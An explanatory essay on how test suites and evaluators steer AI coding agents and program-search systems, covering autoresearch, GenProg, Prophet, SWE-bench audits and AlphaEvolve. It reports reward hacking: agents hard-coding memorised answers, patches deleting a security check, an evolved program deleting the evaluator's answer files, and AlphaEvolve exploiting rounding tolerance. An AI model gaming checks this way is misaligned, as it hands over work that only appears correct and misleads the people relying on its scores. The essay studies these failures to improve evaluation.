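# Evaluation suites as constraints on what programs an AI agent will find

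## How a suite of tests narrows a search over programs

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests or scoring rules for judging a computer program. Programmers have used suites for decades to check code that people wrote. AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands without a person approving each step, use them while writing code. An agent writes a program, runs it against the suite, reads the result and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times. It keeps the programs that score well, so the suite determines which programs remain. Any behavior the suite doesn't check depends on the agent's tendencies and on chance.

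In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, described an experiment that made this loop famous. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy left an agent alone for two days with the code that trains a small language model. The agent could edit one file to improve one metric, with a fixed time limit for each experiment. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training. The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Karpathy called the system autoresearch.

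In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to a working app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran. The agent had to write code that takes a noisy speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses and splits the text between them. It began with a file that returned no answer for any recording. For each experiment, it made one change, saved that version, ran a fixed scorecard and logged the result. It kept the change if the score improved and otherwise went back to the previous version. A run ended after 30 experiments or one hour, or earlier if about 15 experiments had brought no improvement. The agent could read the scorecard but had no permission to edit it.

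### What the person wants and what the suite checks

Suppose a payroll company orders a function that takes a year and returns true if it is a leap year. The intended behaviour is what the person who ordered it wants, whether or not anyone wrote it down, and here that is presumably the Gregorian calendar's rule. The specification is the written statement, perhaps just "return true for leap years". The suite is a list of years with expected answers, and the evaluator is the code, model or person that runs or reads the candidate program and returns a verdict or a score. A few lines of code are enough to evaluate the leap-year function. The evaluator for the tone of a customer-service reply might be a second language model with a list of criteria.

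The specification above does not determine whether 1500 is a leap year. It was one in the Julian calendar then in force, but it is not one if the Gregorian rule is extended back to that date. A programmer might ask which rule to use, but an agent will more likely pick one and carry on, unless the suite includes a test for 1500.

Software teams write tests partly to settle what a specification leaves open. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the software should handle edge cases. A test suite settles the disagreement because somebody has to write down the expected answer. The agent is then held to that answer, even if the person who wrote the test guessed wrong about what the customer wanted. Anthropic recommends using only tasks on which two experts would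 independently reach the same verdict, and writing a reference solution, a known program that passes every check. A reference solution is good evidence that the task is possible, but it is not evidence that bad programs will fail the checks.

### Rejecting, ranking and stopping

A test suite in an agent's loop rejects some candidate programs, ranks the rest, and determines when the search ends.

*TDAD* (2026), which presents a tool for keeping coding agents from breaking code that already works, describes a loop that separates the first two jobs. An agent makes one change to the tool. The loop first runs unit tests, which are small checks of individual functions, and reverts the change if any fail. If they all pass, the loop tries the tool on 5 to 25 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, and scores it by how many it resolves. If the score beats the record,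 the changed tool becomes the new best version. If the score is lower, the loop rolls the change back. It keeps ties so that the agent can explore from there. Over 15 rounds the loop accepted four changes, and the share of tasks resolved rose from 12% to 60%. With so few tasks, the ranking is coarse. One lucky result moves the score by 4 percentage points when there are 25 tasks and by 20 when there are 5.

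The third job, ending the search, has a precedent in software testing. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey of research in that field, gives a stopping rule as one common meaning of a test "adequacy criterion". A tester might stop, for example, once the tests have executed every statement in the program. For an agent, the stopping rule also affects which program it ends up with. If the suite gives only a pass or a fail, the search can end at the first candidate that passes everything, even if a later one would have been better. With a score that can still rise, the agent can keep trying to improve it. The search pressure on the suite is the number of candidates the agent tries, together with how strictly the loop keeps only the best.

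### The passing set and the programs someone wants

Imagine every program the agent could write as points on a very large sheet. A suite draws a boundary around some of them: the passing set, all the programs that it would accept. For a suite of n tests, where input xᵢ should give output yᵢ, the passing set is

{ P : P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n }.

Adding a test to a suite either shrinks the set of programs that pass every test or leaves it unchanged. Some possible programs behave as intended, but nobody has specified exactly which ones.

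The idea comes from program synthesis, the branch of computer science that builds programs automatically from a description. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) defines the problem as finding a set of programs consistent with a list of constraints, each of which limits the output for one particular input. A synthesis algorithm is sound if every program it returns meets the constraints, and complete if it finds all such programs in its language. Because both terms refer only to the constraints, a sound algorithm can still return a program that nobody wants.

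The suite makes errors where the two sets differ. It can accept a program that lacks the intended behaviour (a false positive) or reject one that has it (a false negative). A wrongly accepted program is called a shortcut, whether the flaw is deliberate or an honest bug.

In practice, test suites both reject good programs and accept bad ones. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) includes an audit of a suite for coding agents that found 28 defects in the checks, of which 24 rejected good work and 2 accepted bad work. In one case, three different models produced bit-for-bit identical foreign-currency figures, and all three failed because the reference answer contained a scale factor that the specification never mentioned. In another, a fluid-dynamics task, the evaluator did not recompute a reported figure from the program's own output, a safeguard the suite used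 elsewhere. The three strongest models did write real solvers, between 477 and 1,560 lines long, but the task did not force them to, so their scores were not evidence that they could.

The ratio of 24 to 2 probably makes the suite look better than it is, because bad programs that pass look like successes and draw no attention. When a strong model fails a task that looks easy, someone investigates, although even here the auditors at first blamed the model in every case but one. Published examples also tend to involve good answers being rejected. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose evaluator marked 96.12 as wrong because it expected 96.124991…. The model scored 95% after repairs to the evaluator and the tasks, and with a less restrictive set-up around it.

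In a search, however, a false positive does more harm than a false negative. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) notes that an agent can keep trying after the tests reject a correct program, but the search stops once they accept a wrong one. Researchers in automatic program repair encountered this problem years before language models, when their systems produced patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug.

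### Four tests for a leap year

In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. A suite for the payroll company's function might grow one test at a time.

| Tests so far | A wrong program that still passes | A year it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 true | Always return true | 2023 |
| and 2023 false | Divisible by 4 | 1900 |
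| and 1900 false | Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 2000 |
| and 2000 true | Divisible by 4 but not by 100, unless by 1000 | 1600 |

The mistake in the first row can also occur in real agents. Anthropic warns that testing only whether an agent searches the web when it should can produce one that searches for almost everything, and its own team needed many rounds of work on prompts and tests to get the balance right. Here, a single negative case, 2023, rules out the equivalent mistake.

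Adding 1900 removes "divisible by 4", and adding 2000 removes "divisible by 4 but not by 100". Those two tests work because whoever chose them already knew the exceptions. A tester who instead added 2028, 2032 and fifty other ordinary years would have a longer suite that still accepted "divisible by 4". Few programmers would write the rule in the last row, but it still passes, and removing it takes a test such as 1600 or 3000.

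For any finite suite of visible tests, meaning tests the agent can run while it works, some lookup table passes every test. The lookup table stores the tested years with their answers and returns false for all other years. If the suite gains the test "1996 true", the agent can add a row for 1996.

The usual remedy is hidden tests, which the agent cannot run and which are used only to judge the result. Later experiments have measured how much pass rates drop when these tests are added. A program that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs passes n independently chosen random tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. There are 97 leap years in every 400, so the lookup table is wrong about a quarter of the time and passes ten random hidden tests only about 6% of the time. The rule "divisible by 4" is wrong in just 3 years out of 400, so it passes ten such tests 93% of the time. Random hidden tests are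 therefore good at catching memorised answers, but they usually miss a nearly correct rule. Catching such a rule usually requires a test written for the inputs where it fails.

### Weyuker's criterion

Weyuker (1983), in *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference*, proposed calling a test set adequate if someone could infer the right program from it, a standard that closely fits the leap-year case. According to Fraser and Walkinshaw's *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, Weyuker also built a small system that inferred LISP programs to fit given inputs and outputs.

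The usual alternative is to measure how much of the code the tests execute, and Fraser and Walkinshaw give an example of how that misleads. A function takes a person's height and weight, computes the body mass index and returns a category. Its author typed 21 where the upper limit for "normal" should be 25. Five tests, one for each category from "underweight" to "very obese", execute every branch and every path, and all five give the right answer because none of them has an index between 21 and 25. The test set is complete by the standard of code coverage but fails badly by Weyuker's, since nobody could work out the formula from five rows of heights, weights and categories.

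*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) restates the criterion formally. An inference engine takes the inputs and outputs recorded from running the tests T on the program, and produces a model M of the program. T is adequate if M behaves exactly as the program does. (Weyuker also had a version in which the comparison involves a specification of correct behaviour.) No general procedure can decide whether M and the program are equivalent, so Weyuker suggested requiring them to agree on every item in a second, "reference" test set, which could be randomly generated.

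Walkinshaw and colleagues point out that there is no reason to trust the reference set more than the set it is supposed to validate. Hidden tests have the same problem. If the person who forgot century years in the visible suite also writes the hidden one, it will probably omit them too.

Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, use a weaker standard, under which test cases are adequate if they distinguish the program from every alternative in a given set. The four leap-year tests are adequate against the first three wrong programs in the table, but not once the fourth is added. If the alternatives included a lookup table for every possible suite, no finite set of visible tests would be adequate.

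In the formal version of Weyuker's criterion, adequacy depends on the tests, the program and the inference engine together. The same four years could be enough for an engine that favours short arithmetic rules and already encodes some knowledge of calendars, but useless for one that stores answers. This matters for coding agents because the agent takes the role of the inference engine.

### What the agent tends to propose

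In a hypothetical search, an agent proposes 1,000 candidate programs for a task. Twenty have the intended behaviour, and all of them pass the suite. Another 180 are right on common inputs and wrong on rare ones. Each of these has a 10% chance of passing, so about 18 pass. Five are lookup tables, which also pass, and the other 795 fail. About 43 programs therefore pass, and one picked at random from them has the intended behaviour about 47% of the time.

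Written out, with G genuine programs, H partial ones that pass at rate a, and L lookup tables, the share of passing programs that are genuine is

G / (G + aH + L).

Better tests lower a. The agent's habits fix G, H and L.

| Change to the example | Genuine | Partial that pass | Lookup tables | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | 5 | 47% |
| Partial programs pass 1% of the time | 20 | 1.8 | 5 | 75% |
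| The same, and hidden tests remove the tables | 20 | 1.8 | 0 | 92% |
| Original suite, but only 5 genuine candidates | 5 | 18 | 5 | 18% |

Sharper tests raise the share of passing programs that are correct from 47% to 75%. Most of the shortcuts that still pass are then lookup tables, which hidden tests can remove. The last row uses the same suite as the first and changes only the agent, and four in five passing programs are now wrong.

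Generating 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 does not help, because every number in the first row grows tenfold and the share stays at 47%. Stroebl and colleagues made this argument about real models. They had models of varying strength write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with rather limited tests, and then ran the programs that passed against a much more thorough set of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. So if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can never match it by generating more programs, whatever the computing budget.

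The paper also weighed a benefit of 1 for a correct program against a range of penalties for a wrong one that passes. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because the problems that take many attempts are the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be a false positive. For a weak model and a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The models date from 2024 and their error rates will not carry over to current ones, but the bound still applies because it is arithmetic. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with especially poor tests, as the formula predicts, since partial programs hardly matter where a is near zero.

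### Writing software by searching for it

Karpathy described programming as search well before autoresearch. He argued in a 2017 essay, "Software 2.0", and again in remarks that Willison (2025) reproduced, that people can now get programs they could never write by hand. They specify an objective, such as accuracy at sorting images, and then "search the program space via gradient descent", which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in small steps towards a better score. A coding agent instead searches through source code by making edits, but here too a person specifies the objective and the search produces the program.

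In the 2025 remarks, Karpathy argued that verifiability best predicts which tasks AI will master. The environment has to be resettable, so a new attempt can start; efficient, so many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning an automatic process can score each attempt. A few months later, as Kahn reported, Karpathy broadened the claim, writing that a swarm of agents could work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

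A reward can meet all of those conditions and still be wrong. A suite that tests only 2024 and 2023 is resettable, fast and automatic, but an agent that optimises against it may well deliver the rule "divisible by 4". Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI researchers usually call it reward hacking when an agent raises the score without producing the intended behaviour.

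The Quran experiment shows how much the result can depend on the agent. Askarbekuly and colleagues gave the same task, scorecard and budget to two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for three runs each. The score was a sum of errors, so lower was better, and the blank starting file scored 2.0. Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007. All six runs independently arrived at the same general algorithm, but the Codex programs added memorised answers to it. These are easy to count because verse numbers in this data are six-digit strings. The final programs from Claude Code contained none, and those from Codex contained 39, 19 and 41. When the team scored the answer key itself, it got about 0.008 because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent, and two of the Codex programs scored better than that.

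The team then added a hidden test set and told both agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another. After these changes, the programs no longer contained memorised answers, and the agents' scores on the visible data no longer differed. On the hidden recordings, Codex was better than Claude Code at finding and splitting verses, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, but it did worse elsewhere because it once failed to reject a recording that was not a recitation. The agent that had memorised answers had also written the stronger general program, which the first set of scores could not have shown. Three runs each is a small sample. The team also made all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hidden tests from that of the shorter failure reports, which alone would have made a lookup table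 much harder to fill in.

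## Automatic program repair: patches that pass the tests and do not fix the bug

Automatic program repair applies this loop to existing software. A repair system starts with a program that fails at least one test and generates edits to the code, called patches, until one makes the program pass the whole suite. GenProg was the best known early system. Its creators published its patches, so other researchers could later check them one at a time.

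### How GenProg searches

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of GenProg that could handle programs with millions of lines. GenProg uses genetic programming, a random search modelled on biological evolution. The tests the program already passes represent behaviour to keep, and the failing tests represent the bug.

1. GenProg runs the suite and records which statements each test executes. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1.0. One that passing tests also reach gets 0.1, and one that no test reaches gets 0.
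2. It creates a population of random patches. Each edit picks a statement, favouring high weights, and then deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. The new code always comes from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It scores each patch by the tests that the patched program passes, counting the originally failing tests double. To save time it uses only a sample of the other tests, and runs the full suite on the patches that do best.
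4. It picks high-scoring patches as parents, joins their lists of edits in pairs, drops each edit with a probability of one half, and adds new random edits.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

The team tried GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. To find the bugs, they searched each program's history for revisions that made a failing test pass. They reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the 105, counting a bug as repaired if the patched program passed the test suite. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average, and the cloud computing for all the runs cost $403, or $7.32 per repair.

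### From 55 repaired bugs to two

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, applied the published patches, recompiled the programs and compared their outputs with the correct ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test in the suite they had supposedly passed. That left 18 bugs with a patch that passed every test.

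The evaluator was at fault. For libtiff, a library that handles TIFF images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which usually means success, and did not check the image. PHP's test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's set-up ran it on the patched copy of PHP. If a patch broke the interpreter so badly that the test script crashed, the set-up would count the crash as a pass.

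Qi and colleagues then examined the 110 patches that did pass. They studied each one in context and compared its behaviour with that of the developers' own fix. For every patch they judged wrong, they had a test that the patch failed. Only five of the 110 patches were correct, and those five fixed two bugs.

Most of the wrong patches removed functionality. Of the 110 patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion or a single inserted early return or exit. Often only the failing test used a particular feature, so removing the feature's code made that test pass without breaking any others. One such patch left PHP unable to set certain array elements to integers.

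### An overflow check in libtiff

One of the libtiff bugs was in a security check for integer overflow. A mistake made the check fire on harmless input too. An integer overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the space that stores it, so the stored value can wrap around to a much smaller one. A program that uses this value to reserve memory may reserve too little, which an attacker can exploit.

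| Version of libtiff | Harmless input (in the suite) | Input that overflows (not in the suite) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the faulty check | Check fires by mistake | Check fires |
| GenProg's patch, with no check | Works | Overflow goes through |
| Developers' fix | Works | Check fires |

The suite contained only the first kind of input, so GenProg's patch and the developers' fix both passed. Deleting the check reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code on the victim's machine.

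A single test with an input that causes an overflow would have ruled out the patch. The developers who wrote the suite had little reason to include one, since a programmer who understands what a security check is for will rarely delete it to fix a bug. Qi and colleagues concluded that a suite can be good enough for human developers, who know the program and want it to work, but too weak to guide an automatic search.

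### A repair tool that can only delete

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to test how little GenProg's more elaborate edits contributed. Kali can delete a statement or block, make an "if" always take the same branch, or make a function return early. It had fewer than 1,700 possible patches for each bug, while the earlier systems seem to have had tens of thousands. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

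Kali's creators did not recommend it for fixing bugs, but its patches often pointed to the code that needed fixing. On the libtiff bug, it took 17 minutes to find a passing patch, which changed the same line as the developers' fix. Kali is perhaps most useful as a check on the test suite, because if a tool that only deletes code can pass the tests, passing them is weak evidence of a repair.

Researchers in evolutionary computation already had many such stories, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many of them. In one, GenProg was repairing a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. Its patch made the program return an empty list, which is always in order. A test that the output contains the same items as the input would have caught this. In another story, the scoring code compared each program's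 output with answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and its competitors. More test cases would not have helped, because the program could alter the evaluator. The agent in the Quran experiment could not do this, because it did not have permission to edit the scorecard.

### Adding tests and withholding them

To strengthen the weak test suites, Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and reran GenProg on those bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After the team added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

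The most likely explanation is that GenProg could not express the right fixes. The possible edits of a newer system, SPR, included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have built only three of those patches. A stronger test suite rules out wrong patches, but it cannot add correct ones that the search never proposes. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly found, on 224 bugs from the Defects4J collection, that automatically generated tests could change which patch a repair system produced but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

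Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), judged patches with tests they had kept out of the search. They used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for a course. For each program, the instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated most of a second with a tool that looks for inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution. They let GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, search against one suite and then ran the patches on the other. Because the two suites had different origins, the held-out tests were less likely to omit the same cases as the tests used in the search.

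Patches often broke behaviour that the first suite tested poorly. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break hidden tests as to fix them. Suites that covered more of the code led to better patches, and the instructor's suite led to better patches than the generated one. The generated suite had been built for coverage, so this second result suggests that coverage alone does not explain a suite's value.

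The students could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not which ones. Their own fixes also overfitted, passing the visible suite but failing hidden tests, and the tools performed no worse than the students. These were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers. It does show that hidden-test results need a human baseline, because some of the failures come from the difficulty of the task.

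### Learning which patches people write

Hidden tests can reveal a wrong patch after the search, but they do not help the search find a better one. Prophet, which Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* (2016), presented, uses successful human patches from open-source projects to decide which candidates to test first. For an edit m at a place ℓ in the program, its score is proportional to

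(1 − β)^r(ℓ) · exp(φ(m, ℓ) · θ).

Here r(ℓ) is the rank of place ℓ in a list of possible bug locations, and β sets how quickly the score decreases down that list. Prophet ranks the locations by comparing the statements that failing and passing tests execute. φ is a list of yes-or-no features of the edit, such as whether it puts a condition around a function call. Prophet learns the weights θ that make the human patches in its training data most probable. It then runs the suite on candidates in order of score.

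Prophet successfully fixed a bug in PHP's isset function, which can check whether a string has, say, a thousandth character. If the string is shorter, isset should return false, but PHP could also produce an error message. One of the 6,957 tests in Prophet's suite failed because of the bug. The correct patch put a condition around the line that produces the message. Another patch returned from the function before setting its result, and it passed all 6,957 tests because the test that had failed didn't check that result. Prophet ranked this patch lower because it had learned from human patches to penalise a return inserted before a later assignment. Prophet's patch was identical to the developers' fix, even though its training data for this bug included no patches from PHP.

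Long and Rinard evaluated Prophet on 69 of GenProg's 105 bugs, because the other 36 were deliberate changes to what the software did. For 15 of the 69, the first patch to pass the suite was correct. GenProg had a correct patch for only one of the 69, and Kali for two. SPR, Long and Rinard's earlier system, used hand-written rules to order its candidate patches and got 11. When they removed the features that describe how a patch uses the program's variables, Prophet's count fell from 15 to 10. The suite and the possible edits were the same in these last two comparisons, so the differences came from the order in which the systems tried their candidates.

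### Counting the passing set

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) also measured how many wrong patches such an ordering has to rank below a correct one. They ran SPR and Prophet on the same 69 bugs with 16 different sets of possible edits. For 45 of the bugs, no set contained a correct patch. For the other 24, they let the systems continue for up to 12 hours after finding a first passing patch, and checked whether each passing patch was correct.

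With its standard set of edits, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for bugs outside PHP, of which seven were correct, or about 365 wrong patches for each correct one. For the PHP bugs it found 285, of which 18 were correct, or about 15 wrong patches for each correct one. Long and Rinard attribute the lower ratio to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while every other program in the benchmark has fewer than 1,000. The programs differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the suite, but for three PHP bugs every wrong patch that the systems tried failed the suite.

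GenProg's failure on the stronger suites had suggested that repair systems needed a wider range of edits. Long and Rinard tried this by letting Prophet change any of 2,000 statements instead of 200 and use more complex conditions and expressions.

| Prophet's results | Standard edits | Widest range of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch among the possible edits | 19 | 24 |
| First passing patch was correct | 15 | 6 |
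| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

The wider range contained correct patches for five more bugs, yet Prophet's first passing patch was correct for nine fewer. Some of the loss came from running out of time, because there were far more candidates to run. But when Long and Rinard added only the more complex conditions, such as "less than" and "greater than", Prophet found a passing patch for all 19 bugs in time, and its first passing patch was still correct for only 11 of them, down from 15. Outside PHP, the number of passing patches rose from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from seven to six.

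In the hypothetical search described earlier, increasing the number of candidates tenfold did not change the share of correct programs, because the mix stayed the same. Allowing a wider range of edits changes the mix, because there are usually only one or two correct ways to write a small fix, but many conditions happen to be true on the failing test and false on the others.

### Language-model patches on SWE-bench

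Language models search with much more of the kind of knowledge that Prophet learned from human patches. The usual suites for judging their repairs follow GenProg's pattern. SWE-bench pairs each bug report with tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with tests that must keep passing. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems, which software engineers selected in 2024 after checking that the tasks were clear and the tests fair.

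In a 2025 study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu checked whether patches from three repair systems were correct when they passed SWE-bench Verified. Some passed even though they failed the project's full test suite, because the benchmark ran only part of it. The researchers also generated new tests to compare each passing patch with the developers' fix. About 30% of the passing patches behaved differently from the fix. A difference is not always an error, but on inspection more than a quarter of the patches that differed were certainly wrong. Together, these problems had inflated the systems' scores by 6.2 percentage points.

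*UTBoost* (2025), by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, added tests written by a language model and found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passing. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked people who maintain some of the projects to review passing patches, and they would have rejected roughly half. Maintainers also reject working code that is badly written, so that figure doesn't measure correctness alone.

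The error rates in the 2025 audits are far below GenProg's rate of 105 wrong patches out of 110 that passed the tests. The benchmarks differ, but better test suites probably don't explain most of the improvement, because in both cases developers had written the tests for their own use. Models trained on a great deal of human code propose correct fixes much more often than GenProg did.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, often tests that rejected correct work. In one case the tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a good fix that used any other name would fail. Wrong patches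 that pass were not OpenAI's main reason for abandoning the benchmark, and the audit would have missed most of them. It covered only problems that a model had trouble passing, so it was suited to finding good patches that failed.

About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a model with no prior knowledge of the fixes could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But some models did have prior knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework, had added it around that version. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.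 A model that remembers a fix, like an agent that looks one up, can pass a test that a capable programmer working from the bug report would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorised answers.

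## AlphaEvolve: how the scoring function steers the search

Open problems in mathematics have no reference answer like the developers' fix for a SWE-bench issue, so a search for solutions depends on how its evaluator scores them. Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system for such searches, in 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for another 36. It fell short on the remaining eight.

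### Programs that build, search and generalise

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, it gives some of the better ones to a language model, which rewrites them using any advice from the user. The user's evaluator runs each new program and returns a numerical score, and the highest-scoring programs become the parents of the next round. GenProg evolved patches similarly, but its edits were random. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines, needs thousands of samples, and works with evaluators that run for hours.

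Suppose the task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four lines. In the simplest set-up, each program builds one network, and the evaluator counts its lines and subtracts a penalty for any forbidden loop. A short program can build the best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, so a search over short programs may find it sooner than a search that adds and removes one line at a time.

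When the team only wanted a good mathematical object, it usually evolved programs that search for one. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and receives the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then produce a program that runs millions of fast trials. The programs are often hard to interpret and may be useless for anything else, but this doesn't matter when the mathematicians only want the object. Even a program that printed a stored answer would be welcome, provided the answer was new and the evaluator checked it properly.

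Stored answers become a problem again in what the team calls generalizer mode, where the goal is a program that solves a problem for any size n. The evaluator averages the program's scores over many sizes. One example, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to lay rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy construction takes 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so a grid of side 2025 needs 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048.

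The prompt asked for a construction that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares but unreliable for other sizes, where the best construction is somewhat different. The leap-year suite similarly left out century years. Adding a few sizes such as 30 or 50 to the evaluator would have lowered these programs' scores, although Georgiev and colleagues did not test how long AlphaEvolve would then take to find the general construction.

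The team also varied what the language model could see. When it saw earlier solutions only for small n, it sometimes wrote programs that worked over a wider range, while the evaluator still tested large sizes. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that having less data encourages more fundamental ideas. Showing less data also leaves the model with fewer answers to copy, as the shorter failure reports did in the Quran experiment.

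### Credit for getting closer

One of the 67 problems concerns cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, with minus infinity for an illegal arrangement. Under that score, a pair of cylinders a hair's breadth apart earns no more than a pair on opposite sides of the room, so the search cannot tell which arrangement is worth refining. The team used a continuous score based on distances instead, and the search was faster and more successful. If the cylinders have radius 1, for instance, two of them touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, and a score of this kind could be

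−Σ (dᵢⱼ − 2)²,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j. Every small move towards contact raises it.

A high score of this kind can still be far from a solution. In another problem, the team searched for 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points in the plane with no convex k-sided polygon among them, scoring each set by the number of such polygons. AlphaEvolve got the number down to one for every k up to 8. A solution requires zero, so these near-perfect scores were no progress on the problem. Mathematicians had already proved that zero is impossible for k up to 6.

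Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, because AlphaEvolve ignores a program that gets no score at all. The guide also recommends a large penalty, such as −10,000, for code that fails basic validation, and suggests the same penalty against reward hacking. Partial credit for correctness is hard to combine with a reward for performance. If the score were the share of tests passed plus the speed relative to the original, a program that passed four tests out of five and ran twice as fast would get 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, more than the 1 + 1 = 2 for a correct program at the original speed.

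In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) ranked the parts of the score by importance. Bérczi, a mathematician with early access to AlphaEvolve, wanted programs that rebuild a network from a set of cards, each showing the network with a different point removed. Early programs matched too few cards for the number of matches to guide the search well. Bérczi added credit for getting the total number of lines and the number of lines at each point right, but gave card matches the dominant weight so that these easier goals could not outweigh them. In another experiment, the program had to be a valid pairing of number grids, and any invalid pairing got a very low score whatever its other merits.

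The user's advice can change the result even when the evaluator stays the same. In one problem, the aim was to remove as many points as possible from a finite plane of q² points without breaking a rule about lines. With no hint, AlphaEvolve removed on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then ran it again with the hint that about q√q points could be removed, which is far more when q is large. It immediately removed a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually the full amount. The evaluator would have accepted these better solutions in the first run too, but the language model had not proposed them.

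### Numerical checks with holes

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Tao (2025), one of the project's mathematicians, gives an example in a blog post about it, *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Because computers round decimal numbers, the evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the differences between their distances were too small for the evaluator to detect.

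Another hole opens when a condition has to hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at sample points. Suppose a function f must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is zero at all eleven points, so it passes. Everywhere else it is negative, and at x = 0.05 it equals −1. Testing at every multiple of 0.01 would catch this function but would accept −sin²(100πx). A person would be unlikely to propose either by accident. A search that gains from negative values, however, favours any candidate that goes negative between the sample points.

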